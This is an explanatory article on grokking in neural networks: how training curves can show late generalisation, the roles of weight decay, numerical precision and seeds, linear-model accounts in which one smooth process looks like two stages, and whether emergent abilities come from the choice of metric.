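# Grokking and phase transitions in training: how to tell whether a network learns in stages

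## What grokking is, and what it would mean to learn in stages

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early, performs badly on new examples for a long time, and then starts answering them correctly, with no change to the data or the training procedure. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of known answers. Performance on the training data and performance on new examples usually rise together for a while, and engineers tend to end the run when the two stop improving together. When grokking occurs, the improvement on new examples sometimes comes after a thousand times more training than the network needed to fit its data.

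Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking* and named it after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for deep understanding. It has since become the best-studied case for the larger question of whether training is one smooth descent or passes through stages in which the network learns something qualitatively different from what it learned before. The question is hard to settle because much of the evidence consists of curves, and a bend in a curve can have several causes.

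### An example: addition modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock face with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96. A sum of 97 or more wraps round, so 50 + 60 gives 13. Each of the two numbers can take 97 values, so the whole task is a table of 97 × 97 = 9,409 equations. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on a random half of the table and hides the other half, known as the held-out, test or validation data. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50.

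A lookup table and a rule can both reproduce the training half without error. The lookup table stores each answer separately, so it may contain 50 + 60 = 13 but no useful answer for 51 + 60. The rule computes the sum, so it gives 14 there and the right answer everywhere else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that performance on the held-out half can distinguish the two, because both halves are drawn at random from the same table of equations. If a network fits the training half but fails on the held-out half, it has not captured the rule, since the test equations are of the same kind as the ones it trained on.

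At each training step, the program runs the network on a batch of training equations, measures the error, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce it, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. The program uses held-out equations only to check the network's performance, never to adjust the weights.

Accuracy and loss are two common measures of the error. Accuracy is the share of equations for which the network's top-ranked answer is right. Loss also depends on the network's confidence. The network assigns a probability to each of the 97 possible answers, and the usual loss (cross-entropy) is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the equations. A network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 97, or about 4.57, and an accuracy of about 1%. The loss is zero if the network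 always assigns a probability of 1 to the correct answer.

Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. Zhao describes a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, while one wrong answer stays slightly more probable. The loss drops from about 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy remains zero throughout.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The common form multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, this shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, though updates that reduce the training error can offset the shrinkage. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of the network's weights. Weight decay matters for grokking because it continues after the network has fitted the training data. By then the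 training error has little effect on the weights, and the decay can still shift the network towards solutions that fit equally well with smaller weights. Zhao argues that when a task has a compact rule, a network that uses the rule can fit the data with smaller weights than one that uses a lookup table.

### The discovery

A team at OpenAI first saw grokking by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024). The team was training small networks on modular arithmetic, and as expected, training loss was near zero while loss on unseen equations was rising. Then the person in charge of one run went on vacation and forgot to stop it. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on equations outside its training data.

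For their main example, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 instead of addition. Division by zero is impossible, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. It was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is about 86 weights per training equation, which leaves plenty of room to memorise.

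Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, as the network assigned higher probability to wrong answers, and then began to fall.

The team left weight decay out of this run and extended it to a million steps to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay with λ = 1 and ended at 100,000 steps. Weight decay is therefore not strictly necessary for grokking, but on one task it more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

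They found the same behaviour on many other operations, including addition modulo 97, but only under certain conditions. The delay typically appeared when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training data but did not generalise at any training fraction up to 95%. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, also found that grokking disappears outside a limited range of settings.

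Comparing runs requires exact definitions of when a network memorises its training data and when it groks. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, defines the memorisation step as the first at which training accuracy passes 99%, and the grokking step as the first at which test accuracy passes 95%. The delay is the number of steps between them. Across several hundred small networks, Kataria measured delays from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Kataria also examined 14 runs with a substantial delay more closely. In all of them the weight norm fell between the two steps, to a median of 0.42 of its value at the memorisation step.

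These numbers depend on the thresholds. Zhao notes that raising a threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay, and prefers the ratio of the two steps to their difference. For the division run, the ratio is about a thousand and the difference is close to a million steps, so a reported delay is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it was computed.

### The time constant of a curve

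Arguments about stages often turn on how fast a curve falls, and the usual summary of that speed is a time constant. It comes from the simplest model of a quantity that settles down, exponential decay:

L(t) = c + A·exp(−t/τ)

Here L(t) is the loss at step t, c is the floor that the loss approaches, A is the starting distance above the floor, and τ is the time constant, measured in steps. The loss falls at a rate proportional to its remaining distance from the floor, with a decay rate of 1/τ. Half of the starting distance remains after about 0.69τ steps (the half-life), about 37% after τ steps, and about 5% after 3τ steps.

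Weight decay on its own shrinks a weight very nearly exponentially toward a floor of zero. With a learning rate of η = 0.001, a decay coefficient of λ = 1 and no gradient from the loss, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999. The time constant is τ = 1/(ηλ) = 1,000 steps, so the weight halves in about 690 steps and is down to 5% of its starting value after 3,000.

An exponential of this form can only fall, and it falls ever more slowly. The validation loss in the division run rose for a long time before it fell, so no single exponential describes it. An analyst can still split the curve into pieces and fit a time constant to each. These time constants will almost certainly differ, but treating them as evidence of separate stages of learning requires a further argument, because saying that a network "went through a transition" can mean at least three different things.

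### Three claims that often run together

- A change of shape: a training curve bends, jumps or starts to fall at a different speed.
- A change of kind: the network starts to learn something qualitatively different, such as a rule after a lookup table. This is what it means to enter a new stage.
- A phase transition: in physics, an abrupt change of a system's state as a control parameter varies, sharp only in the limit of infinite size. The freezing of water as the temperature drops is the everyday example.

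A change of shape is the easiest to establish because it is visible in the plot, but part of it may come from how the plot was made. An answer counts as correct only when the network gives it a higher probability than every other answer, so a steady rise in that probability can produce an accuracy that stays at zero and then jumps. Grokking plots also usually have a logarithmic time axis, which gives steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 the same width as steps 100 to 1,000. The rise in validation accuracy in the division run looks late and steep on such an axis, but on a linear axis the interval that contains it covers about nine tenths of the run.

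Even a real bend in a training curve need not mark the start of a new kind of learning. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network to say whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. The network first memorised its 1,200 training strings, using the 27 irrelevant digits as well, and its test accuracy later rose sharply. But most of the weights had moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. The sudden improvement came at the end of this gradual change, when weight decay removed the last weights attached to irrelevant digits.

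Neel Nanda, who worked out how one network performs modular addition, describes grokking similarly in Quanta Magazine, saying that parts of the general solution start to form while the network is still memorising.

Conversely, a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a network learned everything in one continuous process. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many abrupt improvements at different times can add up to a smooth average. They trained a network to add three-digit numbers and grouped the problems by how the loss on each changed during training. Ordinary loss curves separated the problems only by digit position. When they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, the skill of carrying a digit appeared as a separate group.

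A phase transition is a stronger claim than either of the others, and a training curve is poorly suited to support it. The curve shows change over time, whereas a physicist varies a condition such as temperature and measures where the system settles. The curve also comes from a network and a task of one fixed size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that steep curves at a single size are not enough to make the claim testable. A test would need a measure of system size and an order parameter, which is a quantity with clearly different values in the two states. Many papers use "phase transition" more loosely for any sudden change in training, and the term then means only that the curve is steep.

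Evidence for a change of shape is therefore a reason to look for a change of kind or a phase transition, but it is not yet evidence for either.

### Why the distinction matters

This matters in practice for large language models, whose developers rely on loss curves to forecast the results of expensive training runs. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, so developers can predict it for large models from smaller ones, but individual abilities can improve less smoothly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined saved copies of the Pythia language models, a public family with ten versions of each size that differ in their random starting weights. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly, at training steps that varied widely between versions of the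 same size. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten versions did at each of the two largest sizes. This raises the same problem as grokking, that a smooth average can hide sudden gains, but it is not grokking because the models had not first fitted their training text perfectly.

If abilities do arrive in stages, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do next, including things its developers would want to know beforehand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that extrapolation works for average loss but fails for abrupt transitions. Measurements inside the network might give earlier warning, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from researchers who already knew when the change had happened and searched saved copies of the model for signs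 of it.

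## Producing grokking and recording it

Producing grokking takes little compute. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) used a laptop to train a small network on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, or 1,882 equations. The network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers without a transformer's attention mechanism. Training accuracy reached 100% by step 1,000, and test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. The whole run of 400,000 steps took 611 seconds.

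Small changes to this recipe can shorten the delay, remove it, or prevent the network from ever generalising. The settings also interact, so a finding about one often holds only for particular values of the others.

### Task and training fraction

Modular arithmetic remains the usual task, but the choice of modulus and operation can affect whether and when a network groks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a mean delay of 2,086 steps for modulus 53 and 585 for modulus 127, with seven runs each. If the training fraction stays fixed, a larger modulus also means more training equations, so the effect of the modulus is hard to separate from that of the amount of data. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested a transformer they had modified to grok quickly. All ten runs generalised on multiplication modulo 113, but only one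 of ten did on subtraction with the same modulus, and none did on addition modulo 59.

How the numbers are encoded also affects grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, replaced the usual input, which has a separate slot for each number, with a random 14-digit binary code. The compact code made the equations harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. The delay before test accuracy rises therefore depends on how easily a network can memorise the task, as well as on the arithmetic.

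Experimenters usually train on a small fraction of the table, commonly 20–40%, because the delay shrinks as the fraction grows. But more data doesn't always speed up generalisation. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports on small transformers trained to write out the table of scores that the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm uses to align two genetic sequences. These networks generalised in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

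So and colleagues suspect that small random samples contain accidental regularities that help a network find the rule, and that these fade as the sample grows. A simpler task supported this idea, since adding regularities to the training data sped up generalisation on unchanged test data. With the largest alignment datasets, the network also took longer to fit the training data, so the later generalisation was not a longer grokking delay.

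### Architecture and optimiser

Manir and Rupa's results on depth show how easily the effect of one setting can be mistaken for that of another. Four of their five two-layer MLPs grokked, none of the four-layer ones did, and three of the five eight-layer ones, which had extra connections to stabilise training, did. They conclude that deeper networks need stabilising. But in a later experiment, all five plain four-layer networks grokked when they were wider and had a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. Manir and Rupa say the original settings kept a plain four-layer network from memorising at all, so its failure to grok is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

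The activation function, the nonlinear operation that each layer applies, interacts with weight decay in the same way. With the weaker decay, the mean delay was 45,600 steps for networks using GELU and 196,800 for networks using ReLU. With the original settings, GELU networks grokked in none of their five runs and ReLU networks grokked in two.

The position of layer normalisation, which brings a layer's inputs to a standard scale, strongly affects how soon a transformer groks. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) varied this position in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*. Grokking was fastest when they normalised the inputs to the MLP block. When they normalised only the signals that determine which symbols the attention mechanism focuses on, the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes over the data.

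Hampton, Khan and Khan held the internal signals at a fixed length instead. In four comparisons with weight decay, networks without this constraint took 8 to 37 times as long to pass 95% test accuracy, counting only the runs that passed it. The constraint also changes the scale of the network's outputs, so the researchers could not tell which change caused the speed-up.

The optimiser is the rule that turns error gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with tiny gradients can still move quickly. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam as a separate step. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a modified form of gradient descent that reached high accuracy on modular arithmetic after a few passes over the data.

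The effect of a given weight decay λ depends on the optimiser. In Manir and Rupa's tests, the best value was 0.001 for MLPs with SGD and 5.0 for transformers with AdamW, a ratio of 5,000. It is fairer to compare ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, which reduces the ratio to about 170 without accounting for the momentum in their SGD. After tuning λ separately for each architecture, they found a mean delay of 26,800 steps for MLPs and 50,800 for transformers. This ratio of 1.9 replaced an earlier estimate of 1.11, but it is still imprecise because the five transformer runs had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps.

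### Weight decay and the four outcomes

Weight decay is the most reliable control. The table gives Manir and Rupa's results for four-layer MLPs, with three runs at each value.

| Weight decay (λ) | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none: memorised only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
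| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | none: failed to memorise |

For λ between 0.0001 and 0.001, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to λ. Doubling λ once more prevents the network from fitting even its training data.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, had already mapped outcomes of this kind. They varied the learning rates and weight decay of a small network and sorted the runs into four groups:

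- Comprehension: training and validation accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- Grokking: both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, but at least 1,000 steps apart.
- Memorisation: only training accuracy passes 90%.
- Confusion: neither does.

Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on their maps, and they interpreted it as a symptom of badly tuned settings. They removed the delay in one transformer with heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also calculated that, for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, a network needs about 40% of the equations to determine a representation in which the numbers are evenly spaced along a line.

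The four names are still useful, but their boundaries are conventions. The division run that made grokking famous showed little generalisation before step 100,000, so it would count as memorisation under these definitions. One of Manir and Rupa's two-layer networks, which grokked at step 212,000, would also count as memorisation.

### Initial weight scale

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offered a simpler explanation, based on the weight norm, in the follow-up paper *Omnigrok*. They measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each norm, and the corresponding test loss. Training loss followed an L-shaped curve, high at small norms and near zero at all larger ones. Test loss followed a U-shaped curve, lowest in a middle range of norms and higher on both sides. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its test loss is still high. Weight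 decay then shrinks the norm exponentially until it reaches the middle range, which takes longer when the decay is weaker.

On this account, starting with larger weights and using less training data should produce grokking on ordinary data. The three researchers did so with handwritten digits, using 1,000 images instead of 60,000. When they trained a network on film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, it overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000. This later improvement was less sharp than in arithmetic. They also nearly eliminated grokking in arithmetic by holding the norm of the weights at a small value.

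*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports grokking on modular addition with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and a rising weight norm, so grokking does not require a shrinking norm. The norm still looks informative when weight decay is used. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of equal width grokked at root-mean-square weights between 0.016 and 0.025, although their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. Each type of network was run only once.

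### Grokking without weight decay

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the modular division task with Adam and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. In between, the network repeatedly went through a cycle in which the norm of its last layer grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off. They named these cycles slingshots and found that grokking without weight decay almost always began with one. Raising ε, a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by nearly zero, removed both the slingshots and the grokking.

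Later work traced the cycles to rounding, though they had looked like a property of learning. A network gives each possible answer a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Once the network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the logits, which changes none of its answers. At the usual 32-bit precision, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the correct logit leads the rest by about 16.6, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, and its gradient is exactly zero.

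Prieto and colleagues named this failure softmax collapse and showed that it can stop a network from generalising. When they replaced the exponential with a slower-growing function, MLPs grokked without weight decay while their weight norm increased substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. The network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

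Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, connected the collapse to slingshots. The gradients for wrong answers don't round to zero, so they slowly push the weights off course. Meanwhile, Adam adapts to tiny gradients. When the correct answer's gradient returns, Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step, which makes the loss spike. Computing the loss alone at 64-bit precision removed the spikes.

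In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) rewrote the loss calculation to avoid the rounding error. With weight decay, the corrected loss sped up grokking on addition modulo 31 and raised final test accuracy from 94% to 100%. Without weight decay, on the task a² + b² modulo 97, a spike under the standard loss cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while accuracy under the corrected loss rose to 85%.

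Slingshots can still help in some networks. Barron and colleagues explain that, with layer normalisation before the output and no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights, which has the unintended effect of lowering the learning rate. But a jump in accuracy that coincides with a loss spike is poor evidence of a new stage until the experimenter has repeated the run with the loss computed more accurately.

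### Batch size and seeds

Many recent experiments use the whole training set at every step, so a step is the same as an epoch, or one pass over the data. With smaller batches the two differ. Thilak and colleagues used batches of 512, so a training set of 4,656 equations takes about nine steps per epoch. Records of a delay should therefore include whether it was measured in steps or epochs. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) presents evidence that the order of the batches contributes much of the delay in networks trained with SGD, and that a more coherent order can eliminate it. Since grokking also occurs with full batches, batch order cannot be the only cause.

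A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Manir and Rupa's two-layer MLPs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps in four runs, and a fifth run never grokked. The mean of the four delays is 72,000 steps, which is not close to any of them. For the transformer at λ = 5, the mean delay was 24,000 steps with three seeds and 50,800 with five.

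Leaving out runs that never generalise makes an unreliable recipe look fast. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 standard one-layer transformers, one for each combination of five random data splits and five sets of starting weights. Only 8 passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 steps, taking a mean of 37,350 steps. Counting each failure as 50,000 steps raises the mean to 45,952. It is useful to report the number of successes and every seed's result, and to vary the data split separately from the starting weights.

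### What to record

The minimum record is loss and accuracy on both the training and test data. Loss can change while accuracy stays flat, and spikes in training loss reveal slingshots. The record should also include the weight norm, with the last layer's norm as a separate curve. The reported settings should include numerical precision and Adam's ε, since either can determine whether slingshots appear.

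Each curve should appear on both a linear and a logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, everything up to the grokking step in Manir and Rupa's laptop run occupies the first twelfth of the plot.

Frequent measurements matter most early in training. Manir and Rupa list the same network, with the same seed, twice. In one entry it memorises at step 1,000 and groks at step 33,000, and in the other it memorises at 2,000 and groks at 34,000, apparently because they measured less often for the second entry. The delay is 32,000 steps either way, but the ratio of the grokking step to the memorisation step falls from 33 to 17. Saving the weights at each measurement also lets a researcher measure something new later.

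Recording should continue after the network generalises, because test accuracy can fall again. All 25 of Hampton and colleagues' standard two-layer transformers passed 95% test accuracy, but 22 later fell to 95% or lower at least once. Their faster design did so in only 7 of 25 runs, but 20 of its runs ended above 95%, compared with 23 for the standard design.

### Thresholds and fitted curves

Papers use different thresholds for test accuracy, such as 95% in Hampton and colleagues and 99% in Manir and Rupa. Test accuracy in the laptop run levelled off at about 99.35%, so with a threshold of 99.5%, a clear case of grokking would be recorded as a failure. When So and colleagues tried several thresholds on the same multiplication runs, training accuracy crossed the low thresholds well before validation accuracy did, and the gap narrowed at higher thresholds.

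Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit a whole curve instead of choosing a high threshold. They use the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and fit it separately to training and test accuracy:

A(t) = b + a·erf(s(t − t\*))

Here b is the midpoint between the starting and final accuracy, and a is half the distance between them. For a rise from 0 to 100%, both are 0.5. The other two parameters come from the fit. The jump time t\* is the step at which accuracy reaches the midpoint, and the sharpness s determines how quickly accuracy rises there. The middle 80% of the rise takes about 1.8/s steps.

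The relative gap is the test jump time divided by the training jump time, minus 1. If training accuracy jumps at step 500 and test accuracy at step 10,000, the relative gap is 19. The relative sharpness is the test curve's s divided by the training curve's s. The method still has a threshold at the midpoint, but it is less sensitive to noise because the fit also uses the surrounding measurements. Both curves must be roughly S-shaped, so the method doesn't work for runs with large relapses.

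Miller and colleagues applied the method to a linear model trained to copy another linear model, and to an MLP trained to detect whether a string of bits contained an odd number of 1s. They widened the gap in the linear model by bringing the number of inputs closer to the number of training examples, and in the MLP by adding irrelevant random bits. In both models, wider gaps came with less sharp jumps, whether they measured sharpness relative to the training curve or as the steepest slope of test accuracy.

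For the MLP, they suggest that a slow pressure towards simpler solutions controls the late jumps. That can't explain the linear model, which had no weight decay or other such pressure. The linear model's loss falls almost exponentially, so it is falling more slowly when it passes the level that counts as a correct answer, and accuracy rises more gently.

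## How one smooth process can look like two stages

Linear models like the one Miller and colleagues studied are the best case for the view that grokking is one smooth process. On this view, the network does the same thing throughout training. It appears to learn in two stages because parts of the problem converge at different speeds and because of how researchers score the result.

### Steep and shallow directions

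The simplest example is gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. Take two weights, and let x₁ and x₂ be their distances from their best values:

L = ½(ν₁x₁² + ν₂x₂²)

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are the curvatures, which measure how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The slope along the first direction is ν₁x₁, so each step multiplies x₁ by 1 − ην₁, whatever the value of x₂. The second direction behaves in the same way. An independent direction like this is called a mode. Over many steps, x₁ shrinks as exp(−ην₁t). Its part of the loss depends on the square of x₁, so it shrinks twice as fast:

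L(t) = ½ν₁x₁(0)²·exp(−2ην₁t) + ½ν₂x₂(0)²·exp(−2ην₂t)

With more weights, the loss is a sum of exponentials. Each term shrinks at its own constant rate from the first step, so the process has no stages.

Training can still look as if it happens in two stages. Suppose η = 0.01, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, and both distances start at 1. The two parts of the loss then have time constants of 50 and 5,000 steps. After 250 steps, x₂ has barely changed, but the training loss has fallen by 98% because the shallow direction contributed only 1% of the initial loss.

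In linear regression, the curvature along a direction reflects how much the training inputs vary along it. If new inputs vary equally in both directions, the test loss is ½(x₁² + x₂²). At step 250, 48% of that loss remains, and it doesn't fall to 5% until about step 11,500. On a logarithmic time axis, the test loss drops, levels off and drops again.

Amir (2026) proves in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* that this gap has no upper limit. In a model with one fast and one slow mode, the time to reach a low training loss stays bounded as the slow mode gets slower, but the time to reach a low test error grows in inverse proportion to the slow mode's rate.

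### A linear model that groks

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) worked out a full example with many modes. A "teacher" computes a weighted sum of each input's d components, using fixed weights. A "student" of the same form learns to copy the teacher from N examples whose inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The key quantity is r = d/N, the ratio of input dimensions to training examples.

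Let D be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The test loss is the squared length of D, because new inputs vary equally in every direction. The training loss is DᵀΣD, where the matrix Σ records how the N training inputs happen to vary. Gradient descent uses only the training loss, which gives

D(t) = exp(−2ηΣt)·D(0)

The modes are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each mode's eigenvalue ν sets its speed. For large random datasets, the eigenvalues follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. When r is below 1, its density is

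p(ν) = √((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πrν), with ν₋ = (1 − √r)² and ν₊ = (1 + √r)²

With ten samples per dimension (r = 0.1), the eigenvalues lie between 0.47 and 1.73, so all modes converge at similar speeds. At r = 0.9 they run from 0.0026 to 3.80, and the fastest mode converges more than 1,400 times as fast as the slowest.

If the initial error is spread evenly over the modes, both losses are averages over this distribution:

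- Training loss = average of ν·exp(−4ηνt)
- Test loss = average of exp(−4ηνt)

The exponent has a 4 where the bowl had a 2 because this loss has no factor of ½. The two averages differ only in the extra ν in the training loss. Slow modes have a small ν, so they hardly affect the training loss but count fully in the test loss.

Accuracy needs one more definition, since the student outputs a number and not a category. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε (unrelated to Adam's ε). The errors are normally distributed with variance L, so

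accuracy = Erf(√(ε/2L))

Accuracy therefore reaches about 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. Late in training, both losses shrink at the rate of the slowest mode, 4η(1 − √r)², and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up that factor:

delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

For η = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 41 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9. It holds only for very small ε, and the correction shrinks slowly, with the logarithm of 1/ε. At the paper's tolerance of ε = 0.001, solving the full equations gives about 23 steps at r = 0.1 and about 20,500 at r = 0.9. The formula's estimate is too high at r = 0.9 because the training loss reaches its threshold while many faster modes still contribute to it.

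The full equations give these values for r = 0.9:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,410 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

The accuracy columns look like grokking, but the test loss has already fallen 98% by step 2,410, when the student has fitted its training data and gets only 17% of test examples right. With a looser tolerance of ε = 0.1, the student would score about 97% on the test data at that step.

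Levi and colleagues therefore call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". They are right about the apparent change from memorising to understanding, but the lag is real, since at step 2,410 the test loss is nearly 90 times the training loss, whatever tolerance is used to define accuracy. The slow modes increasingly dominate as training goes on, so a time constant fitted to the curve also drifts.

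The model reproduces some other features of grokking. Larger initial weights lengthen the delay, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found in neural networks, but in this model they have the same effect as a stricter tolerance ε. Starting the student with weights six times as large multiplies both losses by 18.5, which is equivalent to dividing ε by 18.5. When r exceeds 1, some directions are missing from the training data, and a share 1 − 1/r of the test loss never goes away.

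Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions matched the equations without any fitted parameters, and a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation approximately did too. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves a similar delay for ridge regression, which adds weight decay.

### How accuracy can jump while the error barely moves

The linear student's test accuracy rises late but gradually, from 17% to 95% over about 20,000 steps. A sudden late jump seems to need something more.

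Amir shows that test accuracy can jump without a sudden change in the network. In a task with two classes, each test example has a margin, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and negative if not. Accuracy is the share of test examples with positive margins. If the margins all rise smoothly and cross zero at almost the same time, accuracy jumps.

Amir constructs a model with two modes and fixed features in which one smooth process looks like two stages. The slow mode determines when the margins cross zero, and what is left of the fast mode determines how far apart in time the crossings are. With decay rates of 1 and 0.1, accuracy rises from zero to 100% between times 6.85 and 7.01, while the squared test error falls by only about 3%. Making the slow mode slower delays the jump in accuracy and makes it steeper.

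This proves that such a model exists, but Amir does not claim that ordinary networks work this way. Amir chose how the two modes combine on test examples to produce the effect. The model's training loss also counts as low before the model has learned the slow mode's part of the training data, so at that point it has fitted the data less completely than a network in a typical grokking experiment.

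The choice of test examples can also create a delay. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier on two classes separated by a narrow gap. Accuracy on ordinary test points reached nearly 100% within about 100 epochs, but accuracy on points close to the boundary rose, dipped, and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs.

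The cause was a small shift in the boundary. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary have almost all the influence on where it lies. If one class has more of these points, they push the boundary away from the correct position, and it returns very slowly. The shift affects few ordinary test points but many of those near the boundary. Vedantam and colleagues note that this is not the usual form of grokking, but it shows that the delay in a single training run can be short or very long depending on the test set.

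### All-or-nothing scores in language models

The best-known version of the argument about scoring is about the size of language models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

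Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, it succeeds with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, with no sudden change. The same arithmetic applies whether p rises with model size or over the course of training.

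Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of digits that needed correcting in the same outputs fell smoothly. Using a larger test set, they also found that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the task, were right more often than chance.

In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images with an error below a cutoff, an ability seemed to emerge. The cutoff plays the same role as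 the tolerance ε in the linear student.

They did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and later work has found changes that a threshold can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracked three models during training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability the models gave to the correct answer showed the same pattern. A third measure, the Brier score, was already improving before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score need not mean better performance on the task.

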